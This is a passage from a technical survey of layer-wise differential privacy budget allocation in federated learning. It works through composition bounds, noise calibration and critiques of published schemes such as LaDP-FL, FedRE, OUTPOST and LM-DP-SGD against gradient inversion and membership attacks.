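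The gap widens with more layers. Suppose each of 50 layers has a noise multiplier of 3.73, which gives $\varepsilon = 1$ for that layer alone. Adding up the layers gives a total of $\varepsilon = 50$, whereas the inequality gives a combined multiplier of $3.73/\sqrt{50} = 0.53$ and a total $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4. If a defender instead wants a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ and splits it evenly by adding up, each layer gets $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, which takes a noise multiplier of about 180 per layer. By the inequality, a multiplier of 26 per layer is enough.

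Meng and colleagues call separate budgets for each layer impractical in deep models because the total ε grows roughly in proportion to depth. This is a fair objection to adding up ε values, but it does not apply to the layer-wise Gaussian mechanism. If a defender splits both the total clipping bound $C$ and the privacy budget evenly over $K$ layers, each layer has a clipping bound of $C/\sqrt{K}$ and a noise multiplier of $\sqrt{K}\,\sigma_*$. Every weight therefore gets noise with standard deviation $C\sigma_*$, the same as without a split.

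The opposite mistake is to report only the largest ε of any layer. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) quotes the *parallel composition* theorem, under which the largest ε is enough when each mechanism uses a separate part of the data. Two hospitals with different patients meet this condition, but two layers of one network don't, because every record affects the gradients of both. For the 50 layers above, this method would report an ε of 1, when the true value is 9.4.

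### A division in a speech model

*Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) divides a privacy budget within a speech transcription system in which an audio encoder feeds a language model. The 316 simulated participants each hold one speaker's recordings and train small adapters in both parts. A trusted server adds the noise. Updates to each weight table are about a tenth as large in the encoder as in the language model.

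Luque and colleagues gave the encoder a 5% share and the language model 95%. They kept the noise the same for every weight and changed the clipping bounds, whereas the three-layer example fixed the bounds and changed the noise. The new bounds are $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$ for the encoder and $\sqrt{0.95} = 0.975$ for the language model. Their squares add up to 1, the square of the original bound, so the total guarantee does not change. The ratio of noise to clipping bound rises from 0.1 to 0.447 for the encoder, but only to 0.103 for the language model.

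Splitting the clipping bound probably makes a typical encoder update stand out more clearly from the noise. Luque and colleagues conclude that an attacker learns 4.47 times less about the encoder's updates, which carry the speaker's voice, but that factor describes the worst case, an update long enough to reach the encoder's bound. After the first rounds, only 5% to 14% of encoder updates were that long. The rest were sent unclipped, with the same noise as before the split. Under a single bound, the language model's large updates had triggered clipping for more than 80% of participants, which shrank their encoder updates too.

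A noise multiplier of 0.1 is also very small. Each round that uses a speaker's recordings has an ε of about 92 for that speaker at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and the encoder's share alone gives an ε of about 11.5. The split is correct, but no division of a total ε of 92 would give meaningful protection.

### Noise on everything the data has touched

The inequality holds only if the assumptions behind it do. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for the common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Layer-wise schemes introduce a few additional hazards.

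A layer without noise has $\sigma_i = 0$, which makes its term in the inequality infinite, so the update has no finite ε. If that layer is the first one and is fully connected, the server can recover a record exactly by division, however much noise the other layers have.

In *LaDP-FL*, the scheme that estimates each layer's leakage by KL divergence, Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) add noise only to layers whose weight norm exceeds a threshold. They reason that small weights reveal little to an attacker, but a layer's input appears in its gradient at full strength however small the weights are. Their claim of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy therefore fails for any participant with a layer left without noise.

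Layers that a participant freezes and never sends need no noise. Everything else computed from the data needs it, including biases, the running averages of normalisation layers, and any accuracy figures the participant reports. McMahan and colleagues treat these as further vectors in the same sum, each with its own clipping bound and noise. A defender might allocate 2% of the budget to the running averages and divide the other 98% among the layers.

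### Shares that do not depend on unprotected data

The proof assumes that $s_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the same with and without the record. If the defender calculates them from private data, one record can change them, and the proof no longer applies to what the participant sends.

Meng and colleagues keep the noise constant and rescale each layer's gradient by a weight. The weight depends on the layer's leakage, which they measure on public data, and on the average length of the layer's gradients in the current private batch. They argue in their proof that calculating the weights causes no privacy loss because it uses only the gradients and the public estimates, but the gradients are the private data.

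Suppose 99 records each have a gradient with length 0.6 in one layer and 0.8 in another, all pointing the same way. The clipping bound is 1, and both layers have the same leakage score. The layer weights are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the summed gradients have lengths of 59.4 and 79.2. Adding one outlier, whose gradient has a length of 100 entirely in the first layer, changes the weights to 0.90 and 0.44 and the lengths of the sums to 89.6 and 44.1. This one record moves the summed gradient by 46, but the noise is calibrated to hide a move of 1.

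The noise level itself can also leak private information. *LaDP-FL* sets the standard deviation of each layer's noise according to how far the participant's private weights have moved from the shared model. When the noise is much larger than the update, anyone who receives a layer with 157,000 noisy weights can estimate that standard deviation to within about 0.2% and use it to infer that distance.

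Tan and colleagues tested clipping bounds based on the median length of private gradients, and they state that this version has no formal privacy guarantee. Luque and colleagues note that a public speech corpus is enough to choose their split of the budget. But they also suggest observing the updates during a few warm-up rounds without noise, which would leave the speakers unprotected in those rounds.

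The defender can safely set each layer's share in advance from the layer's size, or base the shares on leakage measured on public data. It can calculate them from noisy updates that participants have already sent, because processing those updates further uses no more of the privacy budget. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) mentions another option, estimating a statistic from the data with noise added, which uses part of the same budget. A server can also propose the shares, provided that each participant checks that they add up to no more than 1.

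Choosing a division by trial and error also uses some of the privacy budget. If a defender trains ten models on private data, each with a different division, and keeps the best, the choice reveals something about the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, therefore recommends that privacy statements include the privacy loss from tuning.

### Every local step counts

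A participant that trains for many steps and adds noise once, at the end, has to know how far one record can move the final weights, which is called the sensitivity. Once a step uses the record, the weights change, and so does every later gradient, even for batches that don't contain the record. If the participant clips each step's gradient to length $G$ and takes plain gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, each step can add up to $2\eta G$ to the difference in the final weights. For the participant with 240 steps from the first section, a learning rate of 0.01 and $G = 1$ give a sensitivity of 4.8.

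*LaDP-FL* uses $2\eta E G$ as the sensitivity, where $E$ is the number of passes over the data. This is correct only if each pass is a single step. The experiments used two passes in batches of 50, with 100 participants. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were divided equally, each participant had 500 images and took 10 steps per pass. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $G = 20$, the formula gives a sensitivity of 8, but the sensitivity can reach 80 over the 20 steps, so the noise is ten times too small.

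The participant can handle this long chain of steps in two ways. It can clip each layer of the finished update to $s_i$, which bounds the update after any number of steps and protects the participant's whole dataset. Alternatively, it can clip each record's gradient and add noise at every step, then account for the privacy loss over all the steps. The finished weights are computed from results that are already noisy, so the participant can send them without adding more noise.

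### Layers and rounds in one account

Divergences add up over rounds just as they do over layers, even when the noise in one round depends on earlier results. For a participant that takes part in every round, the whole training run has one combined noise multiplier:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2} = \sum_{t}\sum_i \frac{s_{i,t}^2}{\sigma_{i,t}^2}.$$

A hospital that wants $\varepsilon = 1$ after 100 equal rounds needs $\sigma_{\text{total}} = 3.73$, which means a multiplier of 37.3 in each round. If it used the three-layer example's $\sigma_* = 1$ in every round, its $\varepsilon$ would rise from 4.4 after one round to about 92 after 100.

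Li and colleagues prove their guarantee for one round and infer that the entire training is private. They trained for 400 rounds, and the server chose 10% of the participants in each round, so an average participant sent 40 updates. Even if each round met its stated ε of 0.5 and δ of 0.02, basic composition over those 40 updates would guarantee only $\varepsilon = 20$ and $\delta = 0.8$. The ε for a single round is therefore a poor measure of privacy over hundreds of rounds.

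Random selection can reduce the privacy loss. If a training step uses each record with probability $q$, an observer who does not know which records it used learns less about any one of them. The accounting has to merge the layers before applying this reduction. For small $q$ and a noise multiplier $\sigma$, the Rényi loss at order 2 is about $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)$. In the three-layer example, with shares of 2%, 38% and 60%, applying this formula to each layer and adding the results gives $1.30\,q^2$. The correct figure, for the merged release with $\sigma_* = 1$, is $1.72\,q^2$. The sum is too low because the layers all depend on the same random selection, so an observer who sees them together can tell more easily whether the step used the record. McMahan and colleagues' rescaling avoids the error because it turns the layers into one release with one selection step.

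The credit for random selection also depends on keeping the selection secret. A server that picks the participants knows who took part, so choosing them at random gives no protection against that server. A hospital can still take credit for choosing its own patients' records at random if it keeps the choice secret and chooses them the way the accounting assumes. McMahan and colleagues note that most software instead shuffles the data and works through it in fixed batches, a method for which no tight analysis existed when they wrote.

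One recommendation is to keep a *privacy ledger*, a log of every random selection and of the clipping bound and noise of every noisy sum. A separate program later calculates ε from the ledger. A bug in the code that chooses each layer's share of the budget then cannot corrupt the calculation, and the owner can recalculate ε if someone finds a tighter bound on the privacy loss.

The final conversion from noise to ε can also go wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a dozen papers that had applied the textbook noise rule at an ε too large for the rule to hold.

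### The protected unit and δ

The unit that a layer-wise ε protects depends on what step 1 clips. According to McMahan and colleagues, step 1 may clip one example's gradient, the average gradient of a small group of examples, or one participant's entire update.

Sometimes the right unit to protect is the person, rather than the record or the participant. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) considers a person whose data are held by several participants, such as a patient treated at two hospitals. If each hospital holds one record of the patient and guarantees $\varepsilon = 1$ per record, the patient's combined $\varepsilon$ is about 1.5. If each hospital holds many records of the patient, the combined $\varepsilon$ is far higher.

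The allowance δ has to be well below one over the number of units, because a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. *LaDP-FL* sets δ to 0.02, the reciprocal of its batch size. For a participant with 500 images, this procedure would then publish ten of them on average. With a δ of $10^{-5}$, it would publish any image at all only about once in 200 runs.

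## Allocating the budget by how much each layer leaks

Once a defender has chosen the budget shares, the formula $\sigma_i = s_i\sigma_*/\sqrt{p_i}$ gives each layer's noise. Schemes that allocate by leakage estimate it in different ways, using a layer's depth, how its gradient responds to the data, its weights, or the success of a test attack.

Concentrating all the protection on the leakiest layer is risky. Soteria, a defence against gradient inversion, alters only the gradients of a fully connected layer, where its designers found most of the leakage. Wang, Hugh and Li report in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* that later researchers still recovered the data by leaving that layer out when they matched gradients.

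### Giving the first layers the smallest share

A defender who expects layers near the input to leak most can fix the shares before training. In a five-layer network, for example, each layer could get twice the share of the one before it:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget share | 3.2% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 51.6% |
| Noise relative to equal shares | 2.49 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

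This schedule uses no private data, so it meets the validity conditions from the previous section as long as every layer gets its noise. If the whole update has $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the first layer alone has an ε of about 0.15, compared with 0.42 under equal shares. The last layer's own ε rises from 0.42 to 0.7. An attacker who uses all five layers faces $\varepsilon = 1$ either way, so the schedule helps only against attacks that depend on the first layers, such as division on a fully connected input layer. It weakens the protection of the last layers, which reveal the label.

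Noise in the first layer also lowers accuracy more than noise in later layers. In *Refiner*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to one layer's gradient at a time. At a noise variance of 0.1, accuracy was 47.6% with noise in the first layer, 49.6% and 49.5% for the next two, and 51.4% for the final linear layer. They explain that an error in an early layer grows as it passes through every later layer.

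They therefore do the opposite of the schedule above and keep the early layers' gradients the most accurate. Their defence assumes an honest-but-curious server and replaces the record itself:

1. The participant mixes the record with random noise.
2. It adjusts the mixture to keep its gradient close to the real record's gradient. At the same time, it tries to raise the score from a small neural network that estimates how much of an image is noise.
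3. It sends the gradient of the adjusted mixture.

In step 2, the participant weights each gradient entry by the size of the gradient, the size of the weight and a factor $\tau^i$, where $i$ is the layer number and $\tau$ is at most 1. With $\tau = 0.9$, an error in layer 10 counts 39% as much as the same error in layer 1.

An attacker who matches the gradient should then find a noisy image instead of the record. But this defence doesn't guarantee any finite ε, because nothing bounds how much one record can change the gradient the participant sends. That gradient is also designed to resemble the real one, so a classifier that infers a property such as a person's sex directly from gradients may well still work.

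### How a layer's gradient responds to sensitive regions

The ranking of layers by leakage depends on the network and the data, so *FedRE* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures each layer's leakage on each participant's own documents. The shared model detects tampered text in scanned documents such as receipts. One participant may want to protect stamps and barcodes, and another phone numbers, so each marks the sensitive regions in its images. The attacker is an untrusted server or an eavesdropper that tries to reconstruct the images from the model updates.

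1. For each pixel in a marked region, the participant calculates how much layer $l$'s gradient changes when that pixel changes. This is the sensitivity measure of Mo and colleagues, limited to the marked pixels.
2. It averages the results over the region to get the layer's score, $S_l$.
3. It divides its total budget in inverse proportion to the scores:

$$\varepsilon_l = \varepsilon\,\frac{1/S_l}{\sum_t 1/S_t}.$$

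4. It clips the layer's gradient to a length of $C_l$ and adds noise with standard deviation $C_l\sigma_l$, where $\sigma_l = \sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta_l)}/\varepsilon_l$ and $T$ is the number of rounds.

According to the written explanation of the results, sensitive regions receive *more* privacy budget. However, the formula gives less budget, and so more noise, to the layers that respond most to those regions, as the method requires.

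Suppose three layers have scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the total ε is 10. Their separate budgets are 1.4, 2.9 and 5.7, and their noise multipliers are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Their shares of the Rényi loss are 5%, 19% and 76%, because each share is inversely proportional to the square of the layer's noise multiplier. A layer with four times the score of another therefore gets a sixteenth of its share.

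Xiao and colleagues add up the layers' ε values to get a total of 10. If the total δ is $10^{-5}$, divided evenly among the layers, the exact ε for these three noise levels is about 6.0. The participant therefore adds about 50% more noise than a total ε of 10 requires.

The ε applies to the whole record, so the marked regions have no separate guarantee. The noise on a layer hides both the stamp and the blank paper around it.

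The noise levels also depend on private images, which the proof does not allow. A participant could easily fix this by calculating the scores on blank forms filled with invented data. Xiao and colleagues observe that documents in the same format have similar scores, and they average over only ten documents per format.

The tests compare the method with two earlier ways of adding noise, LDP-Fed and BLUR+LUS. The table shows results on the T-SROIE receipts. Overlap measures how well the model finds the tampered area, where 1 is perfect. SSIM measures how closely the attacker's reconstructions match the original images, so lower is safer.

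| | Overlap, ε = 50 | Overlap, ε = 10 | SSIM, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-Fed | 0.523 | 0.430 | 0.792 |
| BLUR+LUS | 0.577 | 0.439 | 0.739 |
| FedRE | 0.601 | 0.448 | 0.676 |

At ε = 10, the accuracy gain over BLUR+LUS is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.015. Participants who trained alone reached an overlap of 0.408, so federated training helped little at this budget. Some of the accuracy gain comes from a separate step, in which the server uses public data to favour updates that seem less sensitive. This step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only public data and updates that already contain noise.

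The clipping bound mattered far more than how the budget was divided among layers. At ε = 50, lowering the bound from 0.20 to 0.15 cut the overlap from 0.601 to 0.322, and at 0.13 the model learned nothing.

The reconstruction scores are harder to trust because they are inconsistent. At ε = 10, Xiao and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.383 and a PSNR of 43.8 decibels for the same images. That PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of less than two brightness levels, which is an almost perfect copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.383 would mean that the attack had failed. The two figures don't match on a scale of 0 to 255 either.

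Shi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Rényi Layer-wise Budget Allocation against Gradient Leakage for Federated Learning*, divide the budget in Rényi terms, which uses it more efficiently than adding up ε values. Their method, FedMSBA, also targets attackers who reconstruct training data. It uses a modified sensitivity, adapts the noise to the model and chooses the better-suited privacy mechanism. They report about 2% better accuracy and 5% better privacy than earlier defences.

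They also report that performance hardly changes with ε and δ, which is a reason for caution. When ε is small, halving it roughly doubles the noise, so accuracy should drop at some point. If it does not, the noise may be too weak to matter at any tested setting, or something else, such as clipping, may limit accuracy. The modified sensitivity also has to bound the effect of every possible record, including outliers. Otherwise, the lower noise weakens the privacy guarantee.

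### The spread of a layer's weights

Calculating FedRE's scores takes a second round of derivatives with respect to the input. Wang and colleagues instead use the variance of a layer's weights, which takes almost no computation. They noticed that the published code for several gradient inversion attacks initializes the network with unusually spread-out weights, drawn between −0.5 and 0.5. With PyTorch's narrower default weights, the reconstructions were much noisier.

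In their defence, OUTPOST, a participant does the following at local training step $i$:

1. It applies the steps below with probability $1/(1 + 0.1i)$, and always at the first step. Otherwise it uses the plain gradient.
2. It sets the smallest 80% of the gradient entries in each layer to zero.
3. It selects the 40% of entries with the highest *Fisher information*, an estimate of how much a weight matters to the model's predictions.
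4. It adds Gaussian noise to the selected entries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the variance of the layer's weights.

In the accuracy tests, a participant with 500 images took about 80 steps per round, of which about 22 would include noise. The noise becomes rarer because Wang and colleagues found that updates leak less after many local steps. Choosing entries by Fisher information makes little difference at these settings because they estimate it from the squared gradient, which ranks entries in the same order as their size. The selected 40% therefore includes every entry that survived step 2.

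OUTPOST does not set noise by depth, but it tends to put more noise on the first layers of an image network. PyTorch draws a layer's starting weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to each unit, which gives a variance of $1/(3m)$. A first layer with 5-by-5 filters on a colour photo has 75 inputs per unit, and a later layer with the same filter size and 12 input channels has 300. The first layer's weights therefore start with four times the variance, so the layer starts with four times as much noise.

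On two sets of small images, OUTPOST reduced accuracy by 3.3% and 2.2% and lengthened training by 3.5% and 1.5%. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to every gradient entry reduced accuracy to 91.5% and 83.1% of its undefended level. This comparison does not hold privacy constant, because OUTPOST adds far less noise.

The tests of protection favoured the attacker by using a single participant, few images and the first round of training. They also started with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, which have a variance of 1/12, so OUTPOST adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.067. For a layer with 300 inputs per unit and default weights, it adds 0.0009, about 75 times less. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in what they call production settings, where the weights start in a narrow range. Accuracy was therefore measured with weaker noise than many of the reconstructions were.

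The better evidence comes from an already trained ResNet-18. In the Fishing attack, a malicious server changes the weights of the classification layer so that one record dominates the gradient. Without a defence, the attack recovered an image from a batch of 128 when no other image in the batch had the same label. Wang and colleagues judged OUTPOST's protection against the attack sufficient.

OUTPOST cannot have a finite ε because the participant never clips its gradients, so one record can change them by any amount, and because many entries receive no noise. Wang and colleagues argue that a light defence is enough because attacks on images are weak once participants take many local steps, but that argument does not carry over to text. Language models often start with weights whose standard deviation is about 0.02, which gives OUTPOST noise of about 0.0003. *TIGER*, the text attack from an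 earlier section, still scored 71.1 out of 100 on one short sequence with three times that much noise. Setting small entries to zero might disrupt the attack, but a defender would have to test this.

A malicious server can also reduce the noise, because it chooses the weights that determine the noise level. In a ReLU network, the server can divide one layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiply the next layer's weights by 100 without changing the network's output. In the first of these layers, the variance and the noise at the first step both fall by a factor of 10,000, while the weight gradients become 100 times larger. Wang and colleagues' tests against the Fishing attack do not cover this trick.

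### How far training has moved a layer

In *LaDP-FL*, Li and colleagues compare each layer's weights after local training with those of the shared model. They trust the server completely. The attacker is another participant, who trains an image generator and uses the shared model to judge its output, hoping to recreate a class of images that only others hold. After local training, each participant treats its layers as follows:

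1. If the length of a layer's weight vector is below a threshold, the participant sends the layer without noise.
2. For every other layer, it applies the softmax function to the local weights and to the shared model's weights. This turns each list of weights into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. It calculates the KL divergence between the two lists and caps it at a bound $B$ to get $P_l$.
4. It adds noise with standard deviation

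$$\sigma_l = \frac{c\,\Delta}{\varepsilon\,P_l},$$

where $\Delta = 2\eta EG$ is the claimed sensitivity and $c$ depends on ε, δ and $B$.

Li and colleagues add the most noise to the layers most similar to those of the shared model. They reason that the attacker sees only the shared model, so a participant's layer is most exposed when it closely matches the corresponding shared layer.

For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the weights. If the weights typically move by 0.01 in one layer and by 0.02 in another, $P_l$ is about 0.00005 and 0.0002, so the layer that moved less gets four times as much noise. This is backwards against a curious server, because the server sees the changes themselves. The layer with the larger changes gets less noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is eight times that of the other layer.

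The threshold in step 1 probably exposes the layer closest to the data. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the length of a layer's weight vector is about $\sqrt{n/3}$, where $n$ is the layer's number of units or filters. ResNet-18 has 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in its last stage, which gives lengths of 4.6 and 13.1. If the threshold were between those values, clients would send the first layer without any noise at the start of training.

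These are the final accuracies (in %) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AdapLDP is the strongest of the five private methods that Li and colleagues compared with their own.

| ε per round | Noise on the whole model | AdapLDP | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.35 | 73.90 | 77.82 |
| 0.3 | 58.58 | 77.12 | 82.29 |
| 0.4 | 60.71 | 83.28 | 87.12 |
| 0.5 | 70.59 | 88.39 | 90.06 |

The headline figure for *LaDP-FL* is an average accuracy improvement of 103%. This average depends heavily on cases where a rival method learned nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a small network with noise added to the whole model reached 1.23% accuracy, about the same as guessing, so the 15.69% for *LaDP-FL* counts as an improvement of 1,176%. The lead over AdapLDP is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for only one of the four combinations of network and dataset.

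*LaDP-FL* measured protection by the distance between the attacker's generated images and the real ones, so a higher score means better protection. For the private class in CIFAR-10, birds, the scores at ε = 0.2 were nearly the same, 147.2 for *LaDP-FL* and 144.6 for noise on the whole model. At ε = 0.5 they were 94.8 and 76.7. The tests did not include an attack by the server on a participant's update.

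The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the noise formula. The privacy theorem makes $c$ proportional to $B$, and $P_l$ cannot exceed $B$, so the divergence can only raise a layer's noise above a minimum. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.02 and the reported training settings, that minimum is a standard deviation of about 57 for every weight. Averaging over the ten participants in a round reduces it to about 18, but most weights in such a network are far smaller than 1, so no layer could work with that much noise. A model with 77.82% accuracy must therefore have had much less noise than the theorem requires, or almost no layers with noise.

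The same formula also makes it puzzling that switching off the divergence reduced accuracy by 16% at ε = 0.2, because under the theorem the divergence never lowers the noise. The cap $B$ only limits large divergences, so the noise grows without limit as a layer approaches the shared model and its divergence approaches zero, although Li and colleagues write that the cap prevents this.

As the previous section showed, the guarantee fails because some layers have no noise, the noise levels come from private weights, and the sensitivity calculation counts passes over the data instead of steps. The δ of 0.02 is also far too large. Lowering it does not help, because the theorem's formula for $c$ gives too little noise when δ is small. For ε = 0.2 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula allows a noise multiplier of 12.1, but the true δ under Balle and Wang's exact condition is about $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$,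 more than twenty times the target.

Li and colleagues also calculate a cumulative budget over the whole training run. They multiply each step's ε by $q$, the batch size divided by the participant's number of records, to account for the privacy that random selection adds. This reduction is not valid here, because the participant adds noise only once, after two passes over all its data, so the selection of batches does not hide which records were used. They report that *LaDP-FL* uses 63% less cumulative budget than noise on the whole model while adding 69% less noise. Less noise at the same sensitivity means a larger ε, so both results can hold only if the calculation ignores the layers without noise.

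If participants trust the server, it can add the noise for them. With ten participants per round and the same protection for each record, this reduces the noise in the shared model by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and still protects every layer.

### Testing each layer with a membership attack

Meng and colleagues measure leakage by attacking the layers of a model trained on public data. They give the smallest share of the budget to the layers where the attack succeeds most. These are usually the deeper layers, so the division is the reverse of a schedule that protects the input. Their method, LM-DP-SGD, is for centralized training and defends against membership attacks by customers who receive a hidden layer's output.

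At each training step, the method does the following:

1. For each layer, it averages the length of the records' gradients in that layer, after dividing each by the record's clipped total length, $C_i = \min(C, \lVert G_i\rVert)$.
2. It multiplies this average by $\text{ER}_l^{\,r}$, where $\text{ER}_l$ is the attack's error rate on layer $l$ and $r$ controls how strongly the division reacts to leakage.
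3. It rescales the results so that their squares add up to 1, which gives the layer weights $w_l$.
4. For every record, it keeps the direction of the gradient in each layer but sets its length to $C_i w_l$.
5. It adds the records together and adds the same amount of noise to every entry.

The noise is constant, but the signal in a leaky layer shrinks. If the weights were fixed in advance, $w_l^2$ would equal layer $l$'s share of the budget. In the 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 without noise, the attack was wrong 40.4% of the time at the first convolutional layer and 26.9% at the eighth. With these error rates and $r = 3$, the value used for that network, the first layer would get about 11 times the eighth layer's share if their gradients had the same norm.

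The table shows the accuracy (in %) of the membership attack on the most exposed of the tested layers. The budget was ε = 5 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ε = 8 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | No noise | Ordinary private training | LM-DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 68.5 | 65.6 |

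The method lowered the peak by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points and kept main-task accuracy within two points of the best competing method, but it made the first layers easier to attack. On CelebA, the attack's accuracy at the first layer rose from 57.1% with ordinary private training to 60.6%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 49.7% to 52.5%, slightly above its accuracy without any noise.

A customer who can choose the layer would choose the one that leaks most, so it makes sense for this service to reduce the peak leakage. But a server in federated training receives the gradients of all layers at once and can combine them, so the peak leakage from a single layer's output is a poor guide to what the server can learn.

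The weights do not preserve the stated sensitivity. Meng and colleagues prove only that each record's rescaled gradient has a length of at most $C$. In the previous section's example, the outlier moved the sum by $46C$, mainly by changing the weights applied to the other 99 records.

The bound gets worse with the batch size. Each of the two sets of weights consists of non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the sets can differ by a distance of up to $\sqrt{2}$. With $n$ other records in the batch, the sum can therefore move by up to $\sqrt{2}\,nC$. An outlier can come close to this if the other gradients all point the same way and lie mostly in one layer, while the outlier's gradient is very long and lies in a different layer. Nothing limits the outlier's influence on the weights, because step 1 uses the unclipped length of its gradient in each layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments,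 an average batch had 500 records, so the worst case is about 700 times the stated sensitivity.

Gradients in real batches point in many directions, and most records resemble one another, so a typical record would move the sum far less than this. That may be why the attacks did not reveal a problem. But the guarantee has to cover the worst record, and the reported ε of 5 or 8 does not.

Two of the previous section's safe ways to set shares would fix the method. The defender can measure the typical gradient length in each layer on the public dataset already used for the error rates, and keep the weights fixed. Or it can estimate the lengths from the previous step's noisy gradient, after subtracting the noise's expected contribution. In both cases the sensitivity is $C$ again and the existing privacy calculation is valid.

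A hospital in a federation could then train locally with the repaired method, using error rates from attacks on gradients instead of attacks on hidden-layer outputs.

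## Allocating the budget by layer size and usefulness

Every division of the budget that satisfies the inequality for layer-wise noise gives the whole update the same ε, so a defender can also choose the shares for accuracy alone. The simplest rules for choosing them use only each layer's clipping bound $s_j$ and number of weights $d_j$.

### Four rules

For $K$ layers with $D$ weights in total, the rules are:

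| Rule | Budget share $p_j$ | Noise $\sigma_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | $s_j^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$ | $\sigma_* \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ |
| Equal shares | $1/K$ | $\sigma_* s_j \sqrt{K}$ |
| Proportional to size | $d_j / D$ | $\sigma_* s_j \sqrt{D/d_j}$ |
| Proportional to the square root of size | $\sqrt{d_j} / \sum_i \sqrt{d_i}$ | $\sigma_* s_j \sqrt{\sum_i \sqrt{d_i} / \sqrt{d_j}}$ |

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added equal noise to every layer when training a next-word predictor like those in phone keyboards. They clipped either the whole update to a bound $S$ or each of the $K$ layers to $S/\sqrt{K}$. With 763,430 users, the model matched the 17.5% accuracy of training without noise, at $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$ for a user's entire history. Private training took about 60 times as much computation,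 because each round averaged updates from about 5,000 users instead of 100.

McMahan and colleagues proposed equal shares and size-proportional shares in 2018, in the paper that also introduced joint clipping. They offered both rules as reasonable defaults, without testing them. Tan and colleagues added the square-root rule in 2025.

### How much signal each layer keeps

Tan and colleagues compare the rules by each layer's *signal-to-noise ratio*. This is the squared clipping bound divided by the expected squared length of the layer's noise:

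$$\text{SNR}_j = \frac{s_j^2}{d_j \sigma_j^2} = \frac{p_j}{d_j\,\sigma_*^2}.$$

The second form follows from $\sigma_j^2 = s_j^2\sigma_*^2/p_j$. The clipping bound cancels, so the ratio is proportional to the layer's share divided by its size.

Suppose the three-layer network from earlier, with clipping bounds of 3, 4 and 12 and $\sigma_* = 1$, has 100, 10,000 and 400 weights. The table gives the ratios in ten-thousandths:

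| | Input layer | Middle layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 | 10,000 | 400 |
| *Equal noise:* share | 5% | 9% | 85% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5.3 | 0.09 | 21.3 |
| *Equal shares:* share | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 33.3 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| *Proportional to size:* share | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *Square root of size:* share | 8% | 77% | 15% |
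| Signal-to-noise ratio | 7.7 | 0.77 | 3.8 |

The ratios are tiny because they compare the noise with a single record. If 1,000 clipped gradients all pointed the same way, their sum would be 1,000 times longer and each ratio would be a million times larger.

Equal noise gives the output layer a signal-to-noise ratio 225 times that of the middle layer. The size-proportional rule removes this gap but adds much more noise to the small layers. For the input layer, which has a clipping bound of 3, the noise's standard deviation rises from 13 under equal noise to 31. The square-root rule is a compromise, with the highest ratio ten times the lowest. Tan and colleagues call this rule "SNR-consistent", although only the size-proportional rule makes the ratios equal.

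### Why not maximise the total ratio

A defender might want the division that maximizes the sum of the layers' signal-to-noise ratios, $\frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}\sum_j p_j/d_j$. Each percentage point of budget given to a layer adds the same amount to this sum, however much the layer already has. In the example, one point adds $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $\sum_j p_j/d_j$ if it goes to the input layer, $0.25 \times 10^{-4}$ if it goes to the output layer and $0.01 \times 10^{-4}$ if it goes to the middle layer. The sum is therefore largest when the input layer, the smallest of the three, gets the whole budget, but the other two layers then have infinite noise and learn nothing.

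Tan and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the inverse ratios, $\sigma_*^2\sum_j d_j/p_j$, which becomes very large if any layer's share is close to zero. At the minimum, moving a little budget between layers must leave the sum unchanged, so $d_j/p_j^2$ is the same for every layer and the shares are proportional to $\sqrt{d_j}$.

By this measure, equal shares and size-proportional shares are equally good in any network, since both give $KD\sigma_*^2$. In the example, they give 31,500, compared with 16,900 for the square-root rule and about 108,000 for equal noise.

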